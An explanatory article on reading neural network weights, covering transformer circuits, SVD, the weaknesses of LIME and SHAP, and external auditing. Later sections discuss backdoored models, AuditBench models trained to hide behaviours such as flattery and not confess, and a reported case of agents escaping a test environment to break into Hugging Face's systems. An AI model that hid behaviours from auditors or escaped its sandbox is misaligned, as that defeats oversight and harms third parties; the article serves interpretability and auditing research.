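# Artificial neuroscience: reading the weight matrices of trained neural networks

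## What are a network's weights, and what does it mean to study them directly?

Artificial neuroscience is a loose term for the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image recognisers and most other current AI. Each consists of a fixed sequence of simple arithmetic and a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the arithmetic uses. Engineers design the arithmetic, but an automatic process called training sets the weights, which hold what the network has learned. Anyone who has the file of weights can inspect every number, but the file contains no notes on what each number is for.

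### Neurons, layers and training

The smallest unit of a network is the artificial neuron. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum. One common rule, ReLU, keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1, the inputs 3 and 1 give a sum of 5, so it outputs 5. The inputs 1 and 4 give a sum of −2, so it outputs 0. A positive weight excites the neuron and a negative weight inhibits it.

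A network's activations are the values it computes while processing an input. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay the same after training.

A layer is a set of neurons that all work on the same list of inputs. Its weight matrix is a table in which each row holds one neuron's weights. The matrix turns one layer's list of values into another's. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 neurons has a matrix of four million weights. Mathematicians call a list of values a vector and picture it as an arrow with a length and a direction. In this field, "direction" nearly always means the direction of a vector.

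Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how researchers train a language model. They start with random weights, also called parameters, and have the model predict the next word in a snippet of text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct answer slightly more likely. This cycle repeats trillions of times. Large models have billions or trillions of parameters. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, has 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, and the strongest current models have millions.

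### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models share one design, the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in a form suited to reading weights, and a lot of later work uses its terms.

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a vector at each position in the text that every layer reads from and adds to. The layers alternate between attention and MLP. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next.

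An MLP layer is the part made of neurons. One matrix reads from the residual stream into the neurons, the neurons apply their rule, and another matrix writes the result back. The layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. MLP layers process each position separately. Only attention layers move information between positions, and each consists of several attention heads that work in parallel.

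A head has four matrices: query, key, value and output. Let $x_i$ be the residual vector at the current position and $x_j$ the vector at an earlier one. The head computes a query $W_Q x_i$ and a key $W_K x_j$, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The larger this score is, the more the head takes from position $j$. Written out, the score is

$$x_i^\top \, (W_Q^\top W_K) \, x_j ,$$

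so the query and key matrices matter only through their product. This query-key product determines where the head looks. What the head then carries over from position $j$ is $W_O W_V x_j$, so the value and output matrices also matter only through a product, and that one determines what the head copies. Suppose a head repeats a name from earlier in a sentence. The query-key product makes it attend to the name, and the value-output product makes the name a likelier next word. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable: a researcher can study where a head looks without knowing what it copies, and the other way round.

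Software that runs a transformer never computes these products, because that would be very inefficient. Instead, each head projects its information into a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and works there. If the residual stream has 10,000 entries, the value-output product is a table of 100 million numbers, but all the information it carries still passes through that small space.

The same multiplication works between layers. Because every layer adds to one shared stream, multiplying the output matrix of an early layer by the input matrix of a later one gives the direct effect of the first on the second, even with many layers in between. Elhage and colleagues call the product virtual weights.

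Products have another advantage over single entries. If we rotated the whole residual stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave exactly as before, but nearly every number in those matrices would change. A single entry in a value matrix therefore has no fixed meaning. The product stays the same because the rotation cancels: if $R$ is the rotation, then $(W_{\text{in}} R^\top)(R\, W_{\text{out}}) = W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}}$. Neurons can't be freely rotated in this way, because the activation function applies to each one separately, so an individual neuron can have a fixed meaning that a single entry of the residual stream lacks.

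All this rests on some simplifications. Elhage and colleagues leave out biases, the constants that many networks add to each sum, because a bias amounts to a weight on an input that is always 1. They also set aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each read, which they can merge into the neighbouring weights except for a factor that varies with the input. These omissions are minor, but most of their analysis also leaves out MLP layers and concerns only small models, which they call a major weakness. Without MLP layers, once the attention pattern is known, the rest of the computation is just multiplication and addition, so a chain of matrices can be combined into one. MLP layers prevent this because their neurons apply a nonlinear rule between the matrices.

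### What a matrix reads and what it writes

Matrices can look impenetrable, but the simplest ones have a short description. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Give it an input $(x_1, x_2)$. The top row produces $2x_1 + 2x_2$ and the bottom row produces $x_1 + x_2$, so the output is

$$(x_1 + x_2) \cdot (2, 1).$$

The output always lies along the direction $(2,1)$. Its size depends only on $x_1 + x_2$, which measures how far the input points along $(1,1)$. In the usual shorthand, the matrix reads the direction $(1,1)$ and writes the direction $(2,1)$. The inputs $(3,1)$ and $(4,0)$ both produce $(8,4)$ because their entries have the same sum. The input $(1,-1)$ produces $(0,0)$ because its entries cancel.

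A matrix like this, with one input direction and one output direction, has rank one. The zero output matters in real networks too. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that when weights read directions perpendicular to the activations on a given input, the result is zero and those weights don't affect later computation. A network can therefore contain mechanisms that do nothing on most inputs, and watching the network run on those inputs won't reveal them.

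Most matrices have a higher rank, but every matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces. There are endless ways to choose the pieces. Singular value decomposition, or SVD, is the standard choice:

$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each $v$ is a direction the matrix reads, each $u$ is the direction it writes in response, and each $\sigma$, called a singular value, is the strength of the link between them. All the directions have length one. The read directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the write directions. The pieces run from strongest to weakest. The matrix above has only one piece, with $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, $u = (2,1)/\sqrt{5}$ and a strength of $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.16.

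The matrix with rows $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$ has two pieces. It turns $(1,1)$ into $(4,4)$, a piece of strength 4, and $(1,-1)$ into $(2,-2)$, a piece of strength 2. Any other input is a mixture of those two directions, so its output is the same mixture of their outputs. For instance, $(2,0)$ is $(1,1)$ plus $(1,-1)$, so the matrix sends it to $(4,4)$ plus $(2,-2)$, which is $(6,2)$.

An analyst can approximate a matrix with thousands of rows by keeping only the strongest pieces from its SVD, and no other set of that many pieces gives a closer approximation. But the pieces may not mean anything, because SVD ranks them by strength and requires them to be perpendicular. Nothing in training pushes a network to put its separate functions in perpendicular directions. SVD also does not account for the neurons that come after the matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues liken their own method to an SVD without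 those restrictions. Their method allows more pieces than the rank of the matrix and groups them by their effect further along the network.

### Black-box, activation-based and weight-based study

Researchers can study what a network does in three ways, which differ in the access they need and the claims they support. A backdoor illustrates these differences well. It is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, a model might write sound code unless the request includes a certain phrase.

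Black-box analysis uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Anyone who can send the model requests can do it, so outsiders can study a commercial product this way. It shows how the model behaved on the inputs tested and, with enough of them, supports estimates of how it behaves on similar inputs. A tester will find the backdoor if they happen to try the trigger. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) compares this approach to the period when psychologists studied only observable behaviour because they lacked the tools to look inside.

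Activation-based analysis requires access to a network's internals and a set of inputs to run through it. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarizes the question behind it, for a given input, as "what fired and what did it do?" Researchers can also test whether an active part affects the output by changing or removing its activation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have built tools to separate these responses. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a large set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. A transcoder is a wider, sparser replacement trained to imitate an MLP layer, with units that are easier to interpret than the layer's own neurons.

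Both tools have taught researchers a good deal about what networks represent. But a stand-in has its own weights, and Bushnaq and colleagues argue that its functions differ in form from the original network's, which makes it hard to trace an explanation back to the original parameters. Activation-based methods also share a limitation with black-box testing. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) call activation-based methods reactive because someone must supply the trigger before the activations can show the backdoor.

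Weight-based analysis studies a network mainly through its weights, using little or no input data. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes the task as closer to reading a program than to observing a computation. Chris Olah, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, drew the same analogy in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), comparing the parameters to a compiled program and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. Because the program is finite, a claim about the weights can in principle cover all of the astronomically many possible inputs, including those nobody has tried. A backdoor, for example, is present in the weights even if nobody knows its trigger. Kabra and colleagues trained a language model to spot backdoors by reading weights, and tested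 it on networks of about 2,000 parameters.

The weights alone leave something out, and transcoders make it easy to see what. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use a formula from earlier work by Dunefsky and colleagues for the effect of one transcoder unit, A, on a later one, B:

$$\text{effect of A on B} = \underbrace{\text{activation of A}}_{\text{depends on the input}} \times \underbrace{(\text{direction A writes} \cdot \text{direction B reads})}_{\text{fixed by the weights}}$$

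Anyone can compute the right-hand factor from the file. It gives the strength of the connection between A and B, but not how often A is active or whether A and B ever matter on the same text. Golimblevskaia and colleagues warn that analysing the weights alone can mislead when a unit's behaviour depends on context, and they run the model to check the candidate words they get from the weights.

Olah raises a deeper difficulty in the same 2022 note. A weight connects one activation to another, so nobody can say what the weight is for without some idea of what those activations represent. In the same way, a line of code such as `y = x + 5` means nothing to a reader who does not know what `x` and `y` stand for. The embedding and unembedding matrices at the two ends of a transformer tie directions to words, but activations in the middle have no such direct link, so the approaches overlap in practice.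 *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), for example, presents a method that identifies pieces of the weights by the activation patterns they read and write, and learns both together. A study is weight-based if it sets out to explain the weights, even if it uses some data to do so.

### Wiring, firing and the name

A network's weights correspond to a brain's wiring, and its activations correspond to the firing of neurons. Quanta Magazine likens having both to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron. The weights also show how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits, which is more than neuroscientists hope to get from a map of a brain. A connectome, the full diagram of which neurons in a brain connect to which, includes neither, as Olah points out in the short note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021).

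Neuroscientists had seen the appeal of studying artificial networks by 2016, when the abstract of *Deep Neural Networks* recommended them as model systems, alongside the fly and the mouse, partly because their full connectome is available. In March 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made the proposal that shaped the present field. In *Zoom In*, they asked what would happen if researchers treated "individual neurons, even individual weights, as being worthy of serious investigation". Most interpretability work at the time aimed at simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. Olah and colleagues instead spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of one image classifier, InceptionV1.

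Their best example is a family of neurons that respond to curves, each to a different orientation. Each neuron receives input from a cruder curve detector in an earlier layer through a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each place in a small patch of the image. The strong positive weights lie along the shape of the curve. To test this reading, the team set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the artificial copy behaved much like the original. The example is favourable because position in the grid has a visible meaning, which is rarely true in a language model. Six years later, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applied the idea to individual weights in language models and found short explanations for many of them, but only in models trained to have most of their weights at zero.

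*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) recalls that biologists mapped every neuron and connection in a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, but the map by itself did not explain how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour. A wiring diagram without connection strengths contains much less information than a set of weights, but the example is still evidence against assuming that a complete description of a network's parts will explain how it works. The tools of neuroscience may not provide that explanation either. The Transmitter's *Trading places* cites results that fully explaining a network's circuits can require, in the worst case, a number of silencing experiments that grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

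Researchers usually call this work mechanistic interpretability rather than artificial neuroscience. Olah coined the term. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer. The term was first used for work on weights, in the 2020 essays, whose aim was to understand how neurons work "in terms of their weights". Its meaning has since broadened, and Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses. The broad technical sense covers any research on a model's internals, while the narrow technical sense requires evidence of cause and effect. The two cultural senses refer to a particular community and to interpretability research as a whole. Any study of weight matrices fits the broad technical sense. To meet the narrow one, a researcher who finds a pattern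 in a matrix must also show that the network's output depends on it, usually by removing the pattern and running the network again.

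## Why open the box instead of explaining its outputs?

Reading a network's weights is a slow way to find out why it made a decision. A post-hoc explanation is faster. A separate method produces it after training, often from inputs and outputs alone. People already use such explanations in medicine, law and finance, partly because the methods work on any model. If the explanations were reliable, there would be much less reason to study the weights.

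### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains one prediction at a time. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application. LIME makes many altered copies of the application and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear model, which is a weighted sum of the features, to those outputs. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit. The features with the largest coefficients are the explanation.

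In symbols, $f$ is the bank's model and $x$ is the application. LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{x'} \pi_x(x')\,[f(x') - g(x')]^2 + \Omega(g),$$

where $x'$ runs over the altered copies, $\pi_x(x')$ is larger for copies nearer to $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for using many features. Only the outputs of $f$ appear in the formula, so LIME needs no access to the model's internals.

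LIME can catch mistakes that a model's accuracy doesn't reveal. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts as Christian or atheist with 92.4% accuracy. LIME removed words from the posts and tracked how the predictions changed, which showed that the classifier relied on a quirk of the dataset and would have failed on other documents.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the model's features. Say the bank's model uses two features, income and repayment history. Its average score is 0.3, and it gives one applicant 0.8. To leave a feature out, SHAP fills in values from other applicants. With only this applicant's income the score is 0.5, and with only the history it is 0.4. Income therefore adds 0.2 if it comes first and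 0.4 if it comes second, so its share is the average of the two, 0.3. History adds 0.1 or 0.3, so its share is 0.2. The shares add up to 0.5, the gap between this applicant's score and the average score. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one method that adds up credit in this way has a certain set of desirable properties.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) places both methods in a line of research into why a model made one particular decision. Mechanistic interpretability grew out of the broader question of how a model solves a whole class of problems.

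### Where the explanations fail

LIME and SHAP explain a model by testing it on artificial inputs, which usually look different from real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this difference in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019). They used records of 6,172 defendants in Florida to build a model with three parts. The first labelled people as likely to reoffend purely by race. The second relied on a meaningless feature the team had added to the data. The third distinguished real records from altered copies, then sent the real ones to the racist part and the copies to the harmless one.

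LIME then ranked the meaningless feature first for every defendant in the test set, while the disguised model still made the same decision as the racist one on every real record. The attack worked less well on SHAP. It removed race from first place for 84% of defendants, or 67% when the harmless part used two meaningless features, and the disguised model agreed with the racist one on 91% of real records. A regulator therefore can't rely on either method when the model's owner has a reason to cheat, though the experiment doesn't show that they mislead people about an honestly built model. Someone who could read the program would find the part that detects altered copies.

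Explanations of outputs can also mislead for a model that wasn't designed to fool them, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Suppose a model scores applicants using only their income. SHAP's shares must add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, so income gets the whole gap. If an applicant's score equals the average, income gets a share of zero, even if a slightly higher income would raise the score sharply. A second model could give the same score and the same average but lower applicants' scores as their income rises, and SHAP would explain both models identically.

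The theorem extends this to any number of features and to every method that shares two of SHAP's properties. One is that the shares add up to the gap. The other is that, when features don't interact, each gets the share it would get on its own. Integrated Gradients, another popular method, has both. Suppose a user wants to tell from the shares whether the score rises or falls with income. In the worst case, any test based on the shares satisfies

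$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

where sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the test gives the right answer for models of one kind and of the other. A coin toss does equally well.

This is a worst-case result. It assumes that the possible models include simple piecewise linear functions, which neural networks can represent, and it doesn't cover LIME. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight standard datasets, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing on almost all of them. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds a similar impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes giving credit to groups of features rather than to individual features.

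Access to the weights doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. Most saliency maps use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Software computes gradients by working backwards through the network, so these maps are not strictly black-box. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, yet the maps from two methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, barely changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without training. The maps from plain gradients and ordinary GradCAM did change, so those methods passed the test.

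*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this. It shows that the test's outcome depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes on specially designed images with several objects. The test is therefore a poor way to rank the methods, but it still shows why we shouldn't trust a map just because it looks right. If a map stays the same after the learned weights are removed, we can't use it to learn what those weights did.

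### What testing cannot cover

A tester can run the model many times instead of relying on explanations of its outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this where it's practical. In one example with 10 features, they calculate that if the output can't jump suddenly, about 20,000 runs would reveal over 90% of cases in which a small change to the features matters, with no false alarms. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

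Language models have far too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ different prompts of 20 tokens. A billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than $10^{27}$ of them.

A good sample of prompts can reveal a lot about how a model behaves. If a million prompts drawn at random from real use produce no failures, the failure rate in that kind of use is probably below three in a million. But random testing can miss failures that are rare or deliberately hidden. Suppose someone plants a backdoor that opens only when the prompt contains a particular ten-digit number. That person can open it with one prompt, but a million tests with random ten-digit numbers have only a one in 10,000 chance of finding it, and that assumes the tester already suspects a ten-digit number.

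The weights determine the network's behaviour on every input, so an analyst who understood them well enough could rule out a hidden behaviour instead of just failing to find it. This is the main attraction of weight-based analysis, though it depends heavily on the analyst reaching that level of understanding.

Deception makes outputs even weaker evidence. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares testing a model for deception to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He says the answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it.

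The case for behavioural tests is still strong. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that their results reflect a system's actual behaviour, and that they work whatever is inside it. They are also easy to repeat. Someone deciding whether to use a model cares mostly about what it will do, and a test measures that directly. An account of the weights is useful only if it predicts behaviour, so researchers need behavioural tests to check it.

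### What auditors can see

Outsiders rarely get the weights of a commercial model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) says that an outside regulator investigating an incident usually has only black-box access too, unless the company cooperates. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) finds that companies are becoming less open about their models as competition grows, though some developers publish their weights.

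Outside investigators may see little of the AI systems they examine. In a recent case, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation. Its three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

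The best-known argument for more access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024). They point out that no finite number of queries to a black-box system can guarantee anything about it without further assumptions. One of their examples is a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. A black-box auditor trying to rule this out can only collect conversations in which it doesn't happen. An auditor with internal access can check whether the model's activations distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If they don't, the model has nothing to base such tailoring on.

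Internal access also lets auditors use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, retrain a model briefly to bring out dormant abilities, and study it without its surrounding filters. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) likewise warns that black-box results depend heavily on which techniques the evaluator tries. But hardly any of this involves reading the weights, so it is a good argument for giving auditors the weights file and a weaker one for weight-based analysis, which Casper and colleagues accept has yet to scale.

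Companies have reason not to share a model's weights with auditors, since a leak could give away trade secrets and help people misuse the model. Casper and colleagues suggest ways to keep the weights on the company's own servers. Auditors could run tests remotely or work in a secure room on site, as nuclear inspectors do. Contracts and penalties could discourage leaks, as in financial auditing. A secure room seems better for studying weights, because remote access even to the products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the parameters.

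The evidence on how much access to a model's weights helps is mixed. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. The first team's advantage may have come from the data rather than the weights. Amodei describes a similar exercise at Anthropic in which several teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

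Goyal and colleagues ran experiments with small neural networks as automated auditors, varying how deeply each auditor could access a model, how many queries it had and how large it was. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access when measuring how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. Deeper access was decisive for catching a developer who had swapped one answer for another. Access to a single hidden layer provided most of the benefit when detecting lies by four large language models. All the auditors worked from outputs and activations, so the experiments don't show what access to the weights would add.

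*AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), reports the most awkward result for advocates of internal access. The team trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to disclose it. An AI agent then questioned each model with different tools and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

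With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool that used a second model to write many openings for the target model to continue as plain text. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models. On other models they helped little or made results worse. Sometimes a tool produced good evidence but the agent failed to use it.

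This is a serious result, but it again concerns activations, and the benchmark included no tool for analysing weight matrices. The black-box gains also shrank on models trained from example conversations, and largely disappeared when those models had stronger training against confessing. The result also depends on the behaviours tested, because a wide range of prompts will eventually bring up flattery or AI regulation but is unlikely to include a secret passcode.

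### What a neuroscientist lacks

Studying an artificial network has enormous practical advantages over studying a brain. Researchers can read the strength of every connection, and *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* lists several other advantages. Researchers can also record every neuron without noise on millions of inputs and return to the same unchanged neurons a year later, while neuroscientists get noisy recordings from a limited number of neurons in an animal that will eventually die.

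Every laboratory that downloads InceptionV1 gets an exact copy, with the same car-detecting neuron in the same place, so one group can build directly on another's findings. Researchers can also remove any neuron, fix its value or edit a single weight. In one experiment, they removed features from a game-playing program, which made it blind to one type of enemy but left its other skills intact.

Image networks have the further advantage of containing few distinct neurons, because they reuse the same weights across the whole image. The early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000, compared with about 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain. A small team can study 1,000 neurons one at a time, but not the millions in a large language model.

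Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, notes that neuroscientists often attribute a puzzling result to something they couldn't record, such as input from another brain region. Researchers studying an artificial network can't explain a puzzling result this way, because they have access to every number in the network. If they still can't explain what it does, their methods of analysis are at fault.

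### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applies standard neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Other researchers had photographed the chip and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect. From that map they built a simulation accurate enough to run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording treated these three games as the chip's behaviours.

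They started by disabling transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study brain damage. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling some of the rest stopped only one game. Each of those transistors helps with some basic operation, such as adding two digits, that one game needed and the others didn't, so it would be wrong to conclude that the chip has *Donkey Kong* transistors.

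Other methods misled in similar ways. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. An algorithm that grouped transistors by their connections found several types, but the chip physically has only one. Statistical methods recovered the chip's clock signal and some true links between its parts, along with some false ones. None of the methods produced the description that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out.

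Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a processor is not a brain, that they used classic methods, and that they only observed the games starting up. They suspect they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Researchers can often make a neural network do this by choosing its inputs. The wiring map was also essential, because the simulation could not have existed without it.

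Lindsay thinks artificial networks are a better test of these methods than a microprocessor, because their units add up weighted inputs roughly as neurons do. But the methods can mislead there too. Neuroscientists have long paid attention to neurons that respond strongly to one kind of thing. In artificial networks, such units turned out to matter less than expected, and strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance. Lindsay proposes testing an explanation by using it to predict the result of a new experiment, then running the experiment. This test also suits weight-based analysis, because plausible patterns are easy to find in a large matrix.

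### Backdoors that the weights do not reveal

Even excellent methods would face a mathematical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train its loan model. The firm secretly keeps a key that lets it make tiny changes to any application so that the model approves it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove two results about whether the bank could ever find out, under standard cryptographic assumptions that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm.

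According to one result, any model can be tampered with so that someone who can only run it, and doesn't have the key, has no feasible way to find even one input on which it differs from the original. This greatly strengthens the case against relying on tests alone, because choosing inputs more cleverly wouldn't help.

The other result counts against reading the weights. For some kinds of network, no efficient method can tell a tampered model from a clean one, even given all the weights and the training data. So although the weights determine what a network does on every input, reading them can be of no practical help in finding hidden behaviour.

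The proof covers only networks that learn from randomly generated features, including some with a single hidden layer. It doesn't extend to the way developers train large language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other training methods allow the same kind of backdoor. The proof also assumes a skilled attacker who controls the training, so it doesn't imply that cruder backdoors are hard to find. Still, it shows that inspecting weights isn't guaranteed to expose a dishonest developer. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss defences that don't require finding the backdoor, such as verifying how the training was done or adding random noise to inputs, but each has gaps.

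Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that a common type of attack can't achieve this kind of secrecy. In these attacks, the rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on its training examples. If training installs the rule, the training procedure has learned it from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but that the defender couldn't learn. However, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and the weights alone don't provide them.

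## What can be read from the weights without running the network?

Methods for reading weights differ mainly in how they assign meaning to the two things a weight connects. These can be neurons whose roles researchers already know, as in an image classifier, or words, as in a language model. Researchers have also used short phrases, the units of sparse autoencoders and, for a network that does arithmetic, sines and cosines. Reading the weights doesn't require giving the network any inputs, but the meanings often come from earlier runs.

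### Circuits in an image classifier

The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are the simplest example of this procedure. Olah and colleagues first worked out what the neurons in neighbouring layers respond to, partly by finding or generating images that strongly excite each one. They then looked at the grid of weights between each pair of neurons. Many pairs have two sets of weights between them with a ReLU in the middle, so they multiplied the two sets together and ignored the ReLU.

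Cruder detectors excite a curve detector if their orientation is similar to its own and inhibit it if their orientation is opposite. If the two differ slightly, the positive weights are stronger on the side of the curve where the orientations match better. The weight grids for different orientations are rotated copies of one another.

The same approach works for some neurons that detect whole objects. The weights of one car detector make it respond to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. The network detects dog heads with two mirrored chains of neurons, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each chain inhibits the other, and neurons in a later layer respond to both.

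Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, found that the hand-built curve detectors responded much like the originals across a range of radii and orientations, so the mechanism is enough to make a curve detector. But the originals also have many smaller weights whose role nobody has explained, and the similar responses don't prove that these weights do nothing.

This kind of reading fails when a neuron has several meanings. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them could stand for any of 25 connections. Reading neuron by neuron can also miss features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same early layers and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known family.

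### Tables of words

Neurons in a language model rarely have such a visible meaning, but a path through the model that starts and ends at tokens does. The simplest case is a transformer with no layers, which only embeds and unembeds a token. The product of its two matrices, $W_U W_E$, is a table with a row and a column for every token. Each entry is the amount by which the current token raises or lowers the score of a possible next token. Such a model can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but nothing that depends on earlier words.

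Elhage and colleagues extended this to a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP. They multiplied out the whole model and got a sum with one term for each path from input to output:

$$\text{scores at position } i \;=\; W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_{h}\sum_{j} A^{h}_{ij}\; \big(W_U W_O^{h} W_V^{h} W_E\big)\, t_j .$$

Here $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, and $A^h_{ij}$ is the share of head $h$'s attention from position $i$ that goes to position $j$. The attention shares change with the text, but the product in brackets is fixed and is again a table from tokens to tokens.

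A toy example shows the multiplication. Take a residual stream with two entries, in which the embedding of "Rome" is $(1,0)$ and that of "Oslo" is $(0,1)$. The head's value-output product is

$$W_O W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which turns $(1,0)$ into $(0,2)$ and $(0,1)$ into $(3,0)$. The unembedding scores "Italy" by the second entry of the stream, "Norway" by the first, and "snow" by half the first minus half the second. Multiplying everything together gives the virtual weights between words:

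| Next word | If the head attends to "Rome" | If the head attends to "Oslo" |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2 | 0 |
| Norway | 0 | 3 |
| snow | −1 | 1.5 |

We can tell without running the model on a sentence that this head links capitals to countries, because the table shows it. When the head attends to a capital depends on a second table, $W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E$, which gives the attention score for every pair of current and earlier tokens.

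Together the two tables describe patterns of an earlier token, the current token and the likely next token. Elhage and colleagues looked up the largest entries and found that most heads in their one-layer models use much of their capacity for copying. A copying head attends to an earlier token that could plausibly come next and raises that token's score. Some copying makes up for how the software splits text into tokens. A name like " Ralph" is one token after a space, but at the start of a paragraph it becomes "R" and "alph". When the current token is "R", some heads attend to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the score of "alph".

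The tables also predict mistakes. Suppose one head helps the model complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". When the current word is "in" or "at", the head attends back to "keep" and raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay". Because its output depends only on "keep", it must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind. They would be hard to explain without looking at the weights, but they follow from the head using one product to determine where it attends and another to determine what it writes.

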